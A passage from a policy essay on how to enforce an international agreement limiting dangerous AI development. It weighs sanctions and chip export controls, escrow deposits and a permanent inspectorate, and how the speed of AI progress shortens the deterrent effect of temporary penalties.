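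The largest difference from nonproliferation sanctions is who is likely to cheat. Miller found that those sanctions worked mainly by deterring states that depended on the United States, so the states that went ahead with nuclear weapons programs were isolated ones. With AI, the states most able to build dangerous systems are the United States and China, the two largest economies and the largest markets for chips. Penalties on Chinese companies that American firms wanted to trade with have often lasted a year or less. A threat to cut off chips would probably restrain Malaysia or the Emirates very well, but they are less likely to build such a system first.

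### A six-month penalty in a fast-moving field

Researchers often measure AI progress by the longest task a model can finish in about half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times during a six-month penalty. A violator that starts with a model that can do two-hour tasks and keeps up with the trend would end the penalty with one that can do tasks of about five hours and 40 minutes. If the doubling time is seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, the figure would be about three hours and 40 minutes.

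So a penalty that would be brief in a trade dispute covers a meaningful stretch of AI development. A slow decision is an even bigger problem. The Security Council took three and a half years to sanction Iran after inspectors reported its breach. That is more than ten doublings at the four-month rate. No forecast is reliable over that many doublings, but the delay would plainly be too long. The Council sanctioned Iraq within four days of its invasion of Kuwait and North Korea within five days of a nuclear test, but both events were much easier to detect than a secret training run.

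The violator might not advance by one and a half doublings, because the trend comes from companies that keep adding chips, and a state under a chip ban couldn't add them as fast. Its lead would also depend on how the other parties respond. It would pull ahead by whatever it gained if they stayed within the agreement, but they would advance too if they resumed their own work. A model that can do tasks almost three times as long also isn't necessarily three times as dangerous or as profitable.

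The speed of the field does change which penalties can deter. A government that believes the next year will decide the race cares little about losses after that. With the earlier 80% chance of a $10 billion yearly penalty, the deterrence formula gives a sanction that never ends or weakens an expected cost of $160 billion at a 5% discount rate. At a 100% rate, which is extreme but fits a government with this belief, the cost falls to $8 billion. The sanction's duration then matters far less than the harm it does in its first months.

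Chip denial does badly on this test because the chips a state already owns keep working. Cutting off rented computing does better, because a data centre can shut out a customer the same day and leave it with no hardware to fall back on. Supporters of the November rule rarely mention that if Chinese companies stop renting from data centres subject to American rules, Washington loses the only form of supply it could stop at once in response to a later breach. The threat of cutting off that supply was only ever partial, since most of China's computing came from elsewhere.

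### Features that could make the penalty last

Snapback let three European governments bring back UN sanctions on Iran without Russian or Chinese consent. Chip suppliers mostly don't need a similar mechanism, because the United States can already stop chip exports by itself, as it did with the H20. It is harder to deal with a president who would rather not act. Congress could make licences for a country lapse every six months unless inspectors confirmed that it was keeping to the agreement. The Pressler Amendment worked roughly like this for Pakistan, except that the president supplied the certificate, and presidents who needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan kept signing until that army had left. For chip licences, the certificate would have to come from somebody who doesn't need the violator's help with anything else.

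Congress can undo even an automatic penalty, as it began to do with the Glenn Amendment within two months of India's nuclear tests, because the law threatened a wheat sale and offered no smaller penalty. Chip controls would be easier to match to the severity of a violation. The January 2026 rule already limits China to half of what American customers buy, and the United States could lower that limit to a quarter for a late report or to zero for a forbidden training run.

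Clear conditions for relief worked well with Libya, where the Security Council suspended its sanctions on the day the suspects arrived. They worked badly with Iraq, which had destroyed its weapons but couldn't prove it. An agreement that required a violator to delete a model would have the same problem, because the violator couldn't prove it had done so. Conditions should instead cover what inspectors can check, such as the number of chips in a data centre, the electricity it uses and the work it is doing. A violator might, for example, have to place its largest data centres under inspection for two years before it could import chips again. The fixed period would also leave it worse off than if it had complied, which merely requiring it to return to compliance would not.

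Money held in escrow could make a violator pay at once, before any trade negotiations. ZTE left $400 million with the US government on those terms. For a state, the sum would have to be much larger, and larger still because the state could keep a trained model after being caught. Suppose cheating is worth $100 billion and the chance of detection is 80%. If the violator lost that gain when caught, an escrow of $25 billion would be enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, because the 20% chance of keeping $100 billion would be offset by the 80% chance of losing $25 billion. If the violator kept the model even when caught, the escrow would have to be $125 billion.

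Few governments would leave that much money within a rival's reach. Western states froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. This shows that such sums can be held abroad, but the freeze has also made other governments more careful about where they keep them. The parties would need a holder they all trusted and a rule for deciding who had cheated, and China and the United States would each expect the other to dispute an unfavourable ruling. Smaller deposits from AI companies would be much easier to arrange, as ZTE's was, but they would deter the companies more than the states behind them.

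Permanent monitors would support these measures, because licences that lapse, graded limits and escrow all depend on someone who can establish what happened. Russia closed the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal, and the UN panel that snapback authorised for Iran in 2025 never had any members because appointments required consensus. To avoid these problems, an AI inspectorate should have no expiry date, and a majority should be able to appoint its staff and publish its findings. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency already makes decisions by majority vote.

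Majority rule keeps the inspectors in their jobs, but it can't make a state let them in. Iran has not let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its enriched uranium since June 2025. An AI agreement could treat refusing access as a breach, so that chip export licences would lapse without anyone having to prove what was inside the building. The United States would have to accept the same terms for its own data centres, because China would otherwise have little reason to sign.
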